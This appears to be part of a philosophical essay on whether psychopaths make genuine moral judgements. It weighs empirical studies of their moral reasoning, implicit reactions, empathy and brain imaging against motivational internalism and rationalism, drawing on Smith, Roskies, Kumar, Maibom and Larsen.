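A correlation of 0.14 is small. Of 100 people with above-average psychopathy, about 54 would give more unusual answers than average, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. Psychopathy accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The figures for moral reasoning and for the unpublished studies were not statistically significant, and the gap between published and unpublished studies suggests that 0.14 may be slightly too high. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* (Cacace, Simons-Rudolph and Dubljević, 2022) found similarly weak relations among 825 American students. Students with stronger psychopathic traits said that people's intentions and the consequences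 of their acts mattered slightly less to them morally, with coefficients of −0.12 and −0.10.

If psychopaths had no idea of right and wrong, we would expect a much larger difference than this. But the average combines very different results. In four samples from one research group, the correlation ranged from −0.33 to 0.29. Fewer than a tenth of all the participants came from forensic or psychiatric settings, so the meta-analysis mostly compares ordinary people who are somewhat more or less callous. If only people at the very top of the scale lack moral understanding, the average could fail to reflect that.

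The total score may also conceal opposite tendencies. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of 60 offenders, found that the four parts of the PCL-R score were related to answers in contrasting ways. If one trait makes people more willing to sacrifice someone and another makes them less willing, the total score may have no relation to their answers.

A more basic problem is that Marshall and colleagues, like other researchers on psychopathy, treated willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the sign of abnormal judgement. By that standard, a conscientious utilitarian philosopher would look morally impaired. The meta-analysis also did not include the moral/conventional task, so its result is not evidence for or against Blair's finding.

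In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at questionnaires on what people consider relevant to right and wrong. People higher in psychopathy tended to be less concerned about harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17). The correlation for harm would mean that about 58 out of 100 people with above-average psychopathy cared less than average about harm. Nichols would predict this kind of difference, although it was not significantly larger than the differences for other moral concerns. Someone who cares less about harm can still understand why it is wrong.

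### A test that takes under a second

All these tests depend on what people say. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2012 forced-choice study, doubts that this is good enough. Psychopaths are articulate and manipulative, so when they call murder wrong they may only be repeating what others expect to hear. His 2026 post *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes a test of automatic reactions that he and his collaborators gave to prisoners. Words such as "murder" triggered negative responses in prisoners with little psychopathy, but did so much less or not at all in highly psychopathic prisoners. Words for bad things unconnected with morality still had their normal effect on the highly psychopathic group.

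The post gives no sample size or figures, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. *Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of this type in detail. The participant sees two words in quick succession, the first in yellow and the second in blue. He has to ignore the yellow word and say whether the blue one names something morally wrong. If the yellow word is "murder" and the blue word is "baking", he should answer "not wrong". But he has to answer very quickly, and his reaction to "murder" may lead him to press the wrong button.

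People make mistakes for several reasons, so the researchers used a model to separate them. A participant judges the blue word correctly with probability I. (This has nothing to do with the I for inaction in the dilemma model.) When he fails to, the yellow word determines his answer with probability U. When neither happens he guesses, and answers "wrong" with probability B. The chance that he mistakenly calls baking wrong is:

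after "murder": (1 − I)U + (1 − I)(1 − U)B

after a neutral word: (1 − I)(1 − U)B

Suppose that I is 0.7 and B is 0.5. A man with a U of 0.4 will make this mistake 21 per cent of the time after "murder" and 9 per cent of the time after a neutral word. A man with a U of 0.1 will make it 16.5 per cent of the time after "murder" and 13.5 per cent after a neutral word. Both men know that baking is harmless, and they are equally good at following the instructions. They differ in how strongly the word "murder" affects them when they are trying to ignore it.

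In the first experiment, Cameron and colleagues gave 65 undergraduates between 400 and 800 milliseconds to answer. Shorter deadlines made the students worse at judging the blue words but did not weaken the effect of the yellow ones, as we would expect if the effect is automatic. Across four experiments, yellow words for wrongful acts had less influence on people with stronger psychopathic tendencies. Unpleasant words with no moral meaning did not show this pattern. This published result resembles the one Sinnott-Armstrong reports from prison, but it concerns a personality trait in people not selected for psychopathy.

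Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths do not make moral judgements in the same sense as other people. They can state the rules but do not appreciate them, and they use moral words in something like the inverted-commas sense that Smith described. He thinks they should therefore have an insanity defence, though he would still confine them securely.

He compares his test with research on implicit bias, but the comparison can be used against him. Many people who sincerely believe in racial equality have automatic reactions that favour one race. We do not usually say that they are only pretending, or that they don't know what equality means. If a sincere belief can exist alongside the opposite automatic reaction, presumably it can exist without any reaction. In another of Cameron's experiments, people who had voted to ban gay marriage reacted more strongly than others to words about it.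 A man brought up to think gay marriage is wrong might still react that way years after changing his mind, and the test would then register a judgement he no longer makes.

Weak reactions could also come from familiarity with violence. A highly psychopathic prisoner is likely to have seen or committed more violence than other prisoners, so the word "murder" may have lost its force for him. Tests of automatic reactions can also be unreliable. *In the I of the beholder* used a different one to measure whether psychopathic people associate themselves with antisocial behaviour. The results varied from study to study, and people's scores changed too much when they retook the test.

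### Whether there is a moral faculty to lose

Sackris thinks the search for a moral incapacity in psychopaths has failed. He cites a systematic review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2020), which covered 25 years of research and concluded that psychopaths appear "equally capable" of making moral judgements. A 2013 review co-written by Sinnott-Armstrong also found no evidence of severe deficits. Sackris mentions an exception, an experiment by Fede and colleagues (2016) in which psychopaths were more likely than other people to label wrongful acts "not wrong". But he is right that nothing in the behavioural research resembles a general inability to tell right from wrong.

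Sackris also offers an explanation, arguing that moral judgement is not a separate ability. People use the same general processes to decide whether an act is wrong as they use for other decisions, and brain-imaging studies have not found a system that serves moral judgement alone. He concludes that nobody can lose moral judgement while the rest of the mind works normally. Describing psychopaths as intelligent but morally colour-blind assumes that this can happen.

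He thinks the same applies to attempts to blame the problem on emotion. Some psychologists think people use their feelings as information in all sorts of decisions, including what to eat and wear. A person with generally weak emotions should therefore have trouble with these everyday choices as well as with morality.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a general ability can fail in one area if the information it needs there is missing. Nobody has a special faculty for judging violin music, for example, but someone who cannot hear high notes will judge it badly and may still judge drumming well. Sackris himself describes an experiment in which Blair measured the skin conductance of 18 psychopathic men as they looked at pictures. They responded less than other men to crying faces but normally to threatening pictures, such as a shark's mouth. A man with this pattern could choose his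 dinner and run from danger without difficulty but still miss what most people notice when they hurt someone.

Sackris's argument therefore counts against a broken moral module but doesn't rule out selective moral blindness. Sinnott-Armstrong's position doesn't depend on a module either. He and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley have argued that nothing unifies all the judgements we call moral. Cameron and colleagues likewise deny that automatic moral reactions are fundamentally different from other reactions, even though they found that psychopathic tendencies were associated with weakness only in the moral reactions.

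### What would decide between them

Sackris's view rests mainly on what psychopaths say when researchers question them, while Sinnott-Armstrong's view rests mainly on how they react before they have time to think. Both findings could be correct, since a person can give the right answers without having the usual reactions. To make progress, researchers would need to give both kinds of test to the same people, including many prisoners who score above 30.

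Researchers would also need to compare psychopaths with people who might react weakly for other reasons, such as homicide detectives and army surgeons, who are used to violence. If these people reacted to the word "murder" as little as psychopaths do, we could not treat a weak reaction as a sign of missing moral understanding, because we don't think detectives and surgeons lack it. If they reacted normally, familiarity with violence would be a less plausible explanation of the psychopaths' results.

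Unfamiliar cases would test moral understanding better than murder and theft. Every adult has heard that murder is wrong, so a psychopath can repeat it. Researchers could instead invent a society with strange customs, describe acts that participants had never considered, and ask which would still be wrong if everyone there approved of them. Someone who had only memorised a list of wrongs would do badly, just as a colour-blind man who has learned that grass is green cannot tell the colour of an unfamiliar fruit.

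If a psychopath did badly at this and had weak automatic reactions, that would strongly support Sinnott-Armstrong's view. If a psychopath did well despite having no automatic reactions, Sackris would count him as making moral judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong might reply that the psychopath was only very good at predicting what other people would say. The two philosophers would then be disagreeing about what it takes to judge an act wrong.

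## Whether someone can judge an act wrong and not care

Suppose a psychopath can classify unfamiliar acts correctly, without just guessing what other people would say, and sincerely judges that robbing a neighbour is wrong, but has no inclination against doing it. Motivational internalists think this is impossible, or at least impossible for a rational person. Whether such a person could exist is a different question from whether reason requires people to be moral, although philosophers often argue about both at once.

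### How internalism differs from rationalism

Internalism concerns the connection between judging an act wrong and being moved not to do it, and leaves open where moral requirements come from. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval of it. Disapproving of an act normally involves some inclination against it, so someone who agrees with Ayer can be an internalist and still deny that reason requires anyone to be moral.

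A rationalist can also reject unconditional internalism. As Montello explains, rationalism implies that anyone who judges an act right has a reason to do it. That person may still feel no motivation to do it, and a rationalist can then call him practically irrational.

The two views often go together because each seems to support the other. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith imagines a voter whose friend persuades her that it would be right to vote for a different party. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for that party. An externalist can explain this as a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith objects that good people do not care about morality in this way. A good father wants his children to be safe because he loves them, not because he wants to do right and has concluded that keeping them safe is right.

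Smith thinks he can better explain why people's motivation reliably follows their moral judgements. If judging an act right means judging that one would want to do it if fully rational, then a rational person who changes her mind about what is right will change what she wants. The reliable connection is therefore some evidence for his rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason. A rational psychopath who sincerely judged an act wrong and did not care would weaken that evidence, but rationalism might still be true.

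### The blind man's colour words

Smith replies to the amoralist by comparing him to a man blind from birth. The man has a machine that lets him feel, through his skin, the surface properties that make objects look coloured to other people. He calls tomatoes red and grass green, and he is right as often as anyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether he has the concept of red, and his accuracy can't settle the matter because both sides accept it.

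Smith thinks the same is true of someone who correctly calls robbery wrong but does not care. An externalist cannot prove that this person makes moral judgements just by pointing out how well he uses moral words. In Smith's view, the person tries to make moral judgements but fails, because being suitably motivated is part of having moral concepts.

This is a good answer to critics who rely on the psychopath's vocabulary, but it gives them no reason to accept Smith's view of moral concepts. Externalists think a person can master these concepts without being motivated to act on them, so they will say that the psychopath makes moral judgements, while internalists will say that he does not. Neither side can use the psychopath as evidence without assuming its own answer to whether moral judgement requires motivation.

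The comparison also suggests a better test. A man who goes blind at forty still knows what red looks like, so he still has the concept. We should therefore look for people who understood morality and cared about it, then stopped caring because of an injury.

### Patients who used to care

Patients with acquired sociopathy seem able to judge an act wrong and not care. One of them, known as EVR, had a successful career, a wife and two children before surgeons removed a brain tumour in 1975. Afterwards he could not keep a job. His marriage ended in divorce, and a second marriage lasted six months. His intelligence was as high as before, and he could still say what people ought to do in difficult social situations.

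Antonio Damasio and his colleagues showed patients like EVR disturbing pictures, including mutilated bodies, which make most people sweat slightly. The patients hardly responded, although they reacted normally to a sudden loud noise. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) uses these findings to argue against unconditional internalism. She calls the patients "walking counterexamples" because she takes their conduct and the missing bodily response as evidence that their moral beliefs do not motivate them.

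These patients are a better test than lifelong psychopaths, because nobody suspects that EVR used moral words insincerely before his operation. An internalist who says EVR used them insincerely afterwards has to explain how losing part of his brain changed what he meant by "wrong" but left his memory and reasoning intact.

Michael Cholbi, an internalist, accepts that the patients understand moral concepts and reason well about them, but doubts that they have moral beliefs. He suggests that they may accept only conditional statements, such as "if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong". Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that this could not explain what the patients say. Someone who accepted only that conditional could not say whether selling people is wrong, because he would have no view on whether enslaving them is wrong.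 The patients answer such questions, and give the same answers as everyone else.

Cholbi also argues that a person believes something only if he behaves as people who believe it characteristically do. Roskies replies that "characteristically" is ambiguous. If it means "always", Cholbi has assumed that moral beliefs always motivate, which is the claim the patients are supposed to disprove. If it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions. She adds that if failing to act on a belief showed that a person didn't hold it, nobody could act against his own beliefs.

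To explain the patients' condition, she also proposes that people need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. In adults, she thinks, it connects moral thinking to emotion and motivation, and the injury breaks that connection. She compares the patients with people who cannot form new memories after damage to the hippocampus, another part of the brain. We do not doubt that these people believe what they remember from before the damage. If she is right, moral beliefs usually move us because of how our brains happen to work, not because being moved is part of having such beliefs.

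Her account is also awkward for Prinz, whose view is false if the patients still make moral judgements without any disposition to feel anger or guilt. To defend it, he has to say, like Smith, that the injury removed something essential to moral judgement. Nichols has less trouble, because he can say that people need emotion to learn morality but may not need it afterwards.

### Whether the patients refute internalism

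Kennett and Fine (2008) maintain in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?* that the evidence from these patients does not undermine internalism. According to Montello, they seem to think Roskies is attacking a straw man. Smith and many other internalists themselves reject the unconditional thesis, and Smith's version makes an exception for "weakness of will and the like".

Roskies would be right to complain that such exceptions make internalism too weak if "and the like" covered everyone who makes a moral judgement and is not moved by it. But Smith can find independent signs that these patients are irrational. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, points out that they neglect their own interests as badly as they neglect morality. After his operation, EVR needed two hours to get ready for work, and sometimes spent a whole day shaving and washing his hair.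 If he wanted to keep his job and knew he had to leave the house, he was failing by his own standards in a matter unrelated to ethics.

This makes the patients a poor test of Smith's practicality requirement. The requirement applies only to people who are practically rational, so only a patient who managed his own affairs well could refute it. The patients could still refute unconditional internalism.

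Jasser concludes that internalism should be about what people judge they ought to do, all things considered, and not only about moral judgements. But widening the thesis does not protect it, because a patient who judges that he ought to leave for work and feels no inclination to go would be a counterexample to the wider thesis too.

A more promising defence is that the patients never reach this kind of judgement about their own situation. Damasio describes a patient who thought of many sensible things to do in an imagined situation, then said he still would not know what to do. Jasser likewise lists difficulty turning abstract claims about what people should do into practical knowledge about oneself. A patient may know that people ought to keep their promises but never conclude that he ought to get up now and keep this one. Internalists can say that the second judgement is the one that moves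 people. Roskies's evidence comes mostly from answers about hypothetical cases, so it does not show whether the patients make the second judgement.

It is also unclear whether these patients lack all motivation. Sweating measures arousal rather than a desire to act, and looking at a picture of a mutilated body does not require judging what to do. When Damasio's team asked patients to describe the pictures aloud, their responses were closer to normal. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) suggests that the patients make weaker judgements about what they ought to do and are therefore less motivated. If so, their judgement and motivation have declined together, as an internalist would expect.

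The patients' moral judgements may not be intact either. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, found that the patients judged failed attempts to cause harm more leniently than other people did. One such attempt is a woman putting sugar in her friend's coffee believing it to be poison, which most people strongly condemn. Roskies says the patients do not seem to have lost the ability to distinguish morality from convention, but Jasser includes insensitivity to the distinction in her summary of the condition.

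The test is also weak because, as Jasser notes, the patients are generally not very violent. A man who drifts from job to job and cannot decide what to wear has obviously changed, but he may never have done something he sincerely judged wrong and not minded. He would be a much better counterexample if he had robbed someone and could explain why he thought it was wrong, yet did not care.

### Treating moral judgement as a natural kind

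The philosopher Victor Kumar tries to avoid the circle by treating moral judgement as a natural kind, something whose nature we discover rather than define. People used to identify gold by its colour and weight. Chemists then discovered that it consists of atoms with 79 protons, so they could show that a shiny yellow lump was not gold without relying on a definition of the word. If moral judgement is similar, psychologists should find out which features occur together in ordinary moral judgements and then check whether psychopaths' judgements have them.

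Kumar's list of features starts with those that Nichols found in core moral judgement: seriousness, and independence of place and authority. Kumar adds that people treat morality as objective, so that when two people disagree, at least one must be mistaken. None of these features is defined in terms of motivation, so externalists and internalists can look for them without first settling their dispute. Having moral concepts is necessary for making moral judgements, but someone who has them might still fail to make such judgements for another reason.

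Research conflicts on whether psychopaths distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. Kumar concludes from it that their capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. If so, they are not clear counterexamples to internalism, because they do not fully make the judgements that are supposed to motivate them. But he also thinks internalism cannot explain their moral deficits.

An internalist might say that someone who only partly judges an act wrong will be only partly motivated. Kumar finds this implausible because the strength of people's motivation does not generally match how fully they make a judgement. Two people may both fully judge that secret government surveillance is wrong, but one campaigns against it and the other does very little.

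Kumar's method depends on moral judgement being a single kind of thing, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley deny. If "moral judgement" is a term like "weed", which covers many unrelated plants that gardeners do not want, researchers could study moral judgements for years without finding anything they all share. An internalist may also object that motivation seems to belong on his list of features, because ordinary people who consider an act seriously wrong, and wrong everywhere, are nearly always motivated against it. Kumar's approach would then allow partial moral judgements but would not show that complete ones can lack motivation.

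### A different emotional normativity

In *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, Tovar-Bohórquez (2026) argues that psychopaths' feelings follow a different pattern, which supports a different set of norms, whereas most people in this debate assume that psychopaths are missing something. A person with this pattern, which he calls "indolent sympathy", can tell what others are thinking and feeling but responds by looking for ways to use or control them. Most people who see that a widow is lonely feel some wish to comfort her, while a psychopath may see an opportunity to get her money.

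Tovar-Bohórquez distinguishes two kinds of moral judgement. First-order judgements come from a person's own feelings and guide what he does. Second-order judgements are things he says because he knows what others approve of. When a psychopath says that lying is wrong, he is usually making a second-order judgement. Tovar-Bohórquez says we should mainly look at how he typically behaves to find out what he really thinks of lying.

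This test has the same fault that Roskies found in Cholbi's. Many people think lying is wrong and lie anyway, some of them habitually. If we always infer people's real views from their conduct, weakness of will becomes very hard to recognise, and internalism becomes true largely because of how we chose to attribute judgements.

Consistently exploiting people also doesn't show that someone has a norm of exploiting them. A pike regularly eats smaller fish, but nobody thinks it is following a rule. A person who accepts a norm can recognise that he has broken it, and may criticise himself or others for doing so. Indifference to our norms gives us no reason to attribute an alternative morality to psychopaths, but we would have some reason if they felt ashamed after sparing an easy victim, or thought that other people ought to exploit the weak.

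Tovar-Bohórquez admits that his hypothesis has no direct experimental support and that nobody has yet developed a way to measure indolent sympathy. He does cite a review of brain-imaging research on psychopathy in which 85.4 per cent of the reported effects in the medial prefrontal cortex were null. This counts against treating psychopaths as if they had EVR's injury. But it is not evidence that they have a different emotional system, because we would also expect null results if psychopaths' brains had no shared peculiarity in that region.

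If Tovar-Bohórquez were right, psychopaths would resemble Nichols's rational Martians, with different feelings and different norms. That would count against convergence only if a psychopath could keep those norms while reasoning correctly from true beliefs. Tovar-Bohórquez argues that the norms are coherent and help psychopaths function socially, but coherent and socially useful norms can still rest on false beliefs or bad reasoning.

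### Rational people who never make moral judgements

Even if internalists are right that psychopaths do not make moral judgements, someone who makes none may still be rational. To defend the claim that ethics follows from rationality, a rationalist therefore has to show that failing to form moral judgements is itself a failure of reason.

Smith's comparison with blindness makes this harder. The blind man may lack colour concepts, but nothing is wrong with his reasoning. A psychopath who is like him lacks something comparable to a sense, which is roughly what Cleckley thought. Sentimentalists can agree and say that the missing sense is emotional.

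Smith's own analysis of moral judgement leads to a different answer. It seems to require only that someone can think about what he has reason to do and what he would want if he thought more clearly. A psychopath who regrets spending his rent money has probably had such thoughts. It is therefore hard to see why he could not make moral judgements, unless they require something besides ideas about reasons and rational desires. If they do, Smith's conceptual claim has left something out.

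Smith might say that the psychopath has the necessary concepts but wrongly believes that a fully rational version of himself would not care about other people. He would not be fully rational while he made this mistake. But it is a mistake only if fully rational people would care about others. The argument therefore depends on convergence and cannot be used to establish it.

The psychopath may never have asked himself what he would want. Failing to ask a question is not always irrational; most people have never wondered whether there is a largest prime number. The failure is more serious when the question bears on a decision one is making. A doctor who prescribes a drug without asking about allergies is careless, because she wants to help her patient and the answer affects whether the drug will help. A con man who never asks whether his victim's interests give him a reason to stop may have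 no aim that the answer would affect. A rationalist needs to explain why the con man should ask anyway.

People whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy provide an unusual test of whether ordinary intelligence is enough to learn morality. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two adults injured this way before they were sixteen months old. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence. Unlike people injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral questions, and they lied and stole without apparent remorse. Roskies takes this as evidence that early damage prevents people from learning moral concepts.

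If ordinary intelligence and a good upbringing were enough to learn morality, these two should have learned it. But they were also bad at planning and took little notice of the future consequences of their actions, so a rationalist can say that the damage impaired their practical reason as well as their emotions. A rationalist would find it much harder to explain someone who had never learned to make moral judgements but looked after his own future sensibly.

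## Whether psychopaths share one deficit, and whether it lies in emotion or in reason

The two adults injured in infancy planned badly and felt little remorse, so they cannot help us separate a failure of reason from a failure of feeling. Psychopaths are supposed to let us separate the two. Nichols and Prinz think psychopaths lack a normal emotional response to suffering, while Kennett thinks they lack a proper grasp of ends and reasons. Both explanations assume that people with the diagnosis share one deficit and that it is more or less complete. Research on empathy gives us reason to doubt that it is complete, and the way clinicians make the diagnosis gives us reason to doubt that it is shared.

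### Self-reports and bodily responses

Psychopaths mostly say they feel as much for other people as anyone does. When Maibom reviewed the research in 2018, she knew of at least four studies in which psychopaths scored normally on a standard questionnaire about concern for others, and only one in which some of them scored low. Researchers tend to dismiss these answers because psychopaths are practised liars. But Maibom points out that psychopaths may be answering honestly without understanding what empathy is, like Cleckley's patient who glibly said he understood.

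Bodily responses are harder to fake. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, call weak emotional experience perhaps the most widely reported finding about psychopaths. Psychopaths tend to sweat less than other people when they see someone in distress, and to jump less at a sudden noise while looking at unpleasant pictures.

Maibom doubts that these tests measure compassion. Sweating and jumping are signs of fear or stress, and someone can be distressed by another person's pain without caring about them. A passer-by who sees a burn victim may feel sick and hurry away, while an experienced nurse stays calm and helps. A weak bodily response therefore doesn't show that psychopaths lack the sympathy that Hume thought morality rests on. It is better evidence for Nichols, whose theory requires only that suffering upsets people.

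### What happens when researchers ask for empathy

Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and their colleagues showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people video clips of hands, some of them being hurt. They also did similar things to the participants' own hands to find which brain areas responded to the real experience. These areas were less active in the offenders when participants simply watched the clips, but the difference became much smaller when the researchers told everyone to empathize with the people in them. Keysers said psychopaths have a switch for empathy and that "by default, it seems to be off", as Yandell reports in *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*.

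Shane and Groat found something similar for unpleasant emotions in general. They showed disturbing pictures to 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. When participants just watched, the high scorers had the weakest responses in brain areas involved in emotion. When the high scorers tried to increase whatever they were feeling, their responses grew, and their ratings of their own emotions matched the scans. Shane and Groat point out that most earlier experiments had only asked people to watch. Such experiments can show that psychopaths do not respond normally, but not that they are unable to.

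Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) obtained a less encouraging result in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of hands and feet, some of them caught in a door or under a heavy object. The prisoners imagined these things happening to themselves in half of the blocks of pictures, and to someone else in the other half. When the 37 prisoners who scored at least 30 imagined their own pain, their brains responded normally, and in some areas more strongly than those of low scorers. When they imagined someone else's pain, their responses were weaker than the low scorers' in several of the same areas, including the anterior insula, which is active when people feel pain or see others in pain.

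Maibom cites psychopaths' normal response to imagining their own pain as evidence that they can empathise, at least with their future selves. But the dispute is about empathy with other people, and a man who winces at the thought of his own finger in a door shows only that he dislikes pain. The prisoners' responses to other people's pain stayed weak even though they deliberately imagined it.

The instructions may explain why Meffert's results were different. She told people to feel with someone, whereas Decety told them to imagine something happening to someone, which a person can do without trying to feel anything. Maibom mentions a later experiment by Decety that fits this explanation. When he told psychopaths to feel with the victims or perpetrators of violence, they had normal activity in the insula.

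We also can't infer empathy from a brain scan alone. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, Meffert's interpretation is somewhat speculative because it rests only on brain activity. Decety and his colleagues themselves note that the areas involved seem to respond to striking events of all kinds. Nummenmaa (2021) found that scenes of violence produced more activity in psychopathic offenders' insular and cingulate cortices than in other people's. If more activity there meant more compassion, these violent men would be more compassionate than other people. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports no significant relation between female prisoners' psychopathy scores and the strength of their responses to other people's pain, although the scores were related to how activity in different areas was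 coordinated.

Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brains may also respond to others fairly normally when researchers ask them to empathise, and abnormally when nobody does. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* reports that psychopathic offenders and autistic people both respond unusually to other people's emotional expressions, though the offenders' responses were weaker. If the two groups share a weak spontaneous response, that response can't by itself explain why so many autistic people care about doing right. This gives Kennett a better version of her argument from autism. But a sentimentalist can reply that autistic people, like the children in the toy hammer experiment, care about someone's distress once they notice it, whereas psychopaths notice it and don't care.

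### Empathy that is weak or unused

Maibom concludes that psychopaths have weak empathy or do not use the empathy they have. She cites measurements of the brain's electrical activity in which psychopaths' first response to another person's suffering was normal, but a later response, which reflects continued attention, was much weaker. They apparently notice the suffering but soon lose interest in it.

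She thinks this is an exaggerated form of an ordinary tendency. People who love their dogs eat meat from factory farms without thinking much about the pigs, and slave owners could be tender towards their own families. Some child molesters feel for adult rape victims but not for children. In each case, people seem to lack empathy for those they have an interest in exploiting. If psychopaths are like this, their callousness depends partly on what they want, and we should expect it to vary between victims.

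Maibom's reading makes it harder to claim that psychopaths are not moved at all by their moral judgements, the last of the five statements that cannot all be true. Philosophers usually support that statement by saying that psychopaths feel nothing for their victims. If they feel a little, a psychopath who judges robbery wrong may also be slightly reluctant to rob, which is all that internalism requires. But an ability to empathise does not move him when he isn't using it, so if his empathy is switched off during a robbery and he sincerely judges then that robbing is wrong, he may still be a counterexample to internalism. The experiments cannot show whether this happens, because they measured participants' responses to pictures and clips, not to their own moral judgements.

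The results also bear on convergence. Smith adapts his account of correct deliberation from Bernard Williams, who counted imagination as part of it. If a psychopath would start to feel for his victims once he tried to, his present indifference is weak evidence of what he would want after deliberating correctly. A sentimentalist can reply that the new feeling would have changed his mind, and that reason did not require him to seek it. Shane and Groat also asked people to reduce their feelings, which surgeons sometimes have good reason to do. A rationalist has to explain why correct deliberation would require a psychopath to increase his feelings rather than reduce them.

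Psychopaths also play the card game better when the procedure makes them pause, so a single habit of attention might explain both their losses and their callousness. That explanation wouldn't clearly favor either side. A rationalist could count attending to the relevant facts as part of reasoning, while a sentimentalist could say that other people's pain holds our attention because it upsets us. But attention probably isn't the whole explanation. Decety monitored the prisoners' eyes to make sure they were looking at the injuries in the pictures. Psychopathic prisoners responded strongly when they imagined the pain as their own, and weakly when they imagined it as someone else's.

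### How much two psychopaths can differ

A man can reach the checklist's North American threshold of 30 without showing five of its 20 traits at all, and those five can include both lack of empathy and lack of remorse. There are 15,504 possible sets of five, and two men who reach 30 this way may share only ten traits.

The European cutoff of 25 allows even greater differences between people who meet it. Full marks on the twelve items about a person's way of life come to 24, so an impulsive, promiscuous man with a long criminal record needs only one point from the eight items about manner and feeling. At the North American cutoff of 30, he needs six, which he could get from charm, grandiosity and lying. A second man, much more like the person philosophers have in mind, could reach 30 with all 16 points for manner and feeling and only 14 of the 24 for his way of life.

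Maibom knew of no research on how often psychopaths have normal empathy. Shane and Groat's figures suggest that extreme cases like the first man are unusual, because their 15 high scorers averaged 12.4 of the 16 points for manner and feeling. But that average is still 3.6 points short of the maximum, nearly two items, and lack of empathy could be one of them. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* describes psychopathy as "the archetypal empathy disorder", but also says that problems with empathy are linked particularly to callous traits. Someone who scores mostly on other traits may have no such problems.

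According to Maibom, researchers now generally agree that psychopathy comes in two types. Primary psychopaths have little anxiety and score high on the emotional and interpersonal items. They tend to con and manipulate people, and are more likely to plan their violence. Secondary psychopaths are anxious and impulsive, and lash out when someone provokes them. The psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman, an early defender of the distinction, thought that secondary psychopaths were emotionally disturbed rather than unfeeling and psychotherapy could help them. In one study Maibom cites, secondary psychopaths paid close attention to emotional faces, but primary ones did not.

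If researchers mix primary and secondary psychopaths, they may find a combination of deficits that nobody has. Suppose ten men in a prison sample plan well but feel nothing for others, and another ten feel normally but cannot plan. On average, the twenty will appear moderately impaired in both feeling and planning. Nichols would be right about only the first ten, and Kennett about only the second. Real samples are messier, but the man who committed a robbery to save himself a walk sounds more like a secondary psychopath, while Hume's knave, if he is a psychopath at all, is a primary one. So even if the robber is irrational, we can infer very little about the knave.

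Michael Koenigs, who has scanned many psychopathic prisoners, accepts much of this. He told PsyPost (2018) that psychopathy is "not a unitary, monolithic disorder" and that different brain circuits may underlie different clusters of traits.

### Conflicting brain scans

If psychopaths share one deficit, brain scans might help to locate it. Blair has long blamed the amygdala, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Timm Poeppl and his colleagues found reduced activity there in psychopaths. But *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs 2020), a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found increased activity in the brain region that includes the amygdala. The two meta-analyses shared 16 publications, but according to Sackris, the second replicated none of the first one's findings. He suspects that the results depend more on the methods of analysis than on any abnormality that psychopaths share.

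Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, again found effects in the amygdala. They call their findings preliminary, and the study was not an independent check because Poeppl was a co-author.

Even a clear result about the amygdala would not show whether psychopaths have a deficit of emotion or of reason. Blair thinks people use this region both to respond to distress and to learn from reward and punishment. A sentimentalist could therefore treat a weak amygdala as a lack of feeling, while Maibom could treat it as a cause of bad decisions. Losing the region also does not necessarily destroy a person's moral understanding. Sackris mentions a patient whose limbic system, which includes the amygdala, was completely destroyed but whose conception of morality had not changed.

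The findings conflict so much that philosophers can usually find a study that suits their argument, as the psychologists Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths warned in 2017. Sackris reports that they also noted that philosophers have been especially drawn to Blair's work without good reason. Nichols, Prinz and Kumar all cite his 1995 experiment, whose main result depends on six men. Rationalists are open to the same criticism if they cite the learning tasks on which psychopaths do badly and leave out those on which they do well.

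Reading review articles instead of single studies would not necessarily have helped. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen describes a project with Jalava, Griffiths and Emma Alcott that covered 38 studies of psychopaths' brain structure. Of the 791 results in these studies, 64 per cent were null, meaning the researchers found no significant effect. In 45 reviews of the field, an average of only 9 per cent of the reported results were null, and 19 of the reviews reported no null results.

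Larsen concludes that there is no reliable evidence of any brain abnormality in psychopaths. But about 284 of the 791 results were significant, when we would expect only about 40 by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Larsen thinks drug use, medication and head injuries, which are common among prisoners, might explain the effects, and he notes that many of the effects go in opposite directions. Journals' preference for positive results may also account for some of the surplus. So the scans leave open whether some psychopaths have unusual brains, but they give us no good reason to think that all psychopaths have the same defect.

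### Whether the diagnosis should go

In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen makes a broader case against the diagnosis, based on research published between 1980 and 2024. He argues that psychopaths are not much more violent than other offenders, and that researchers have not shown that they reliably lack empathy or self-control. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", meaning that researchers keep pursuing it although the evidence has refuted it. In his view, nobody has documented a clear case of someone who fits all the usual descriptions, and courts should stop using the diagnosis.

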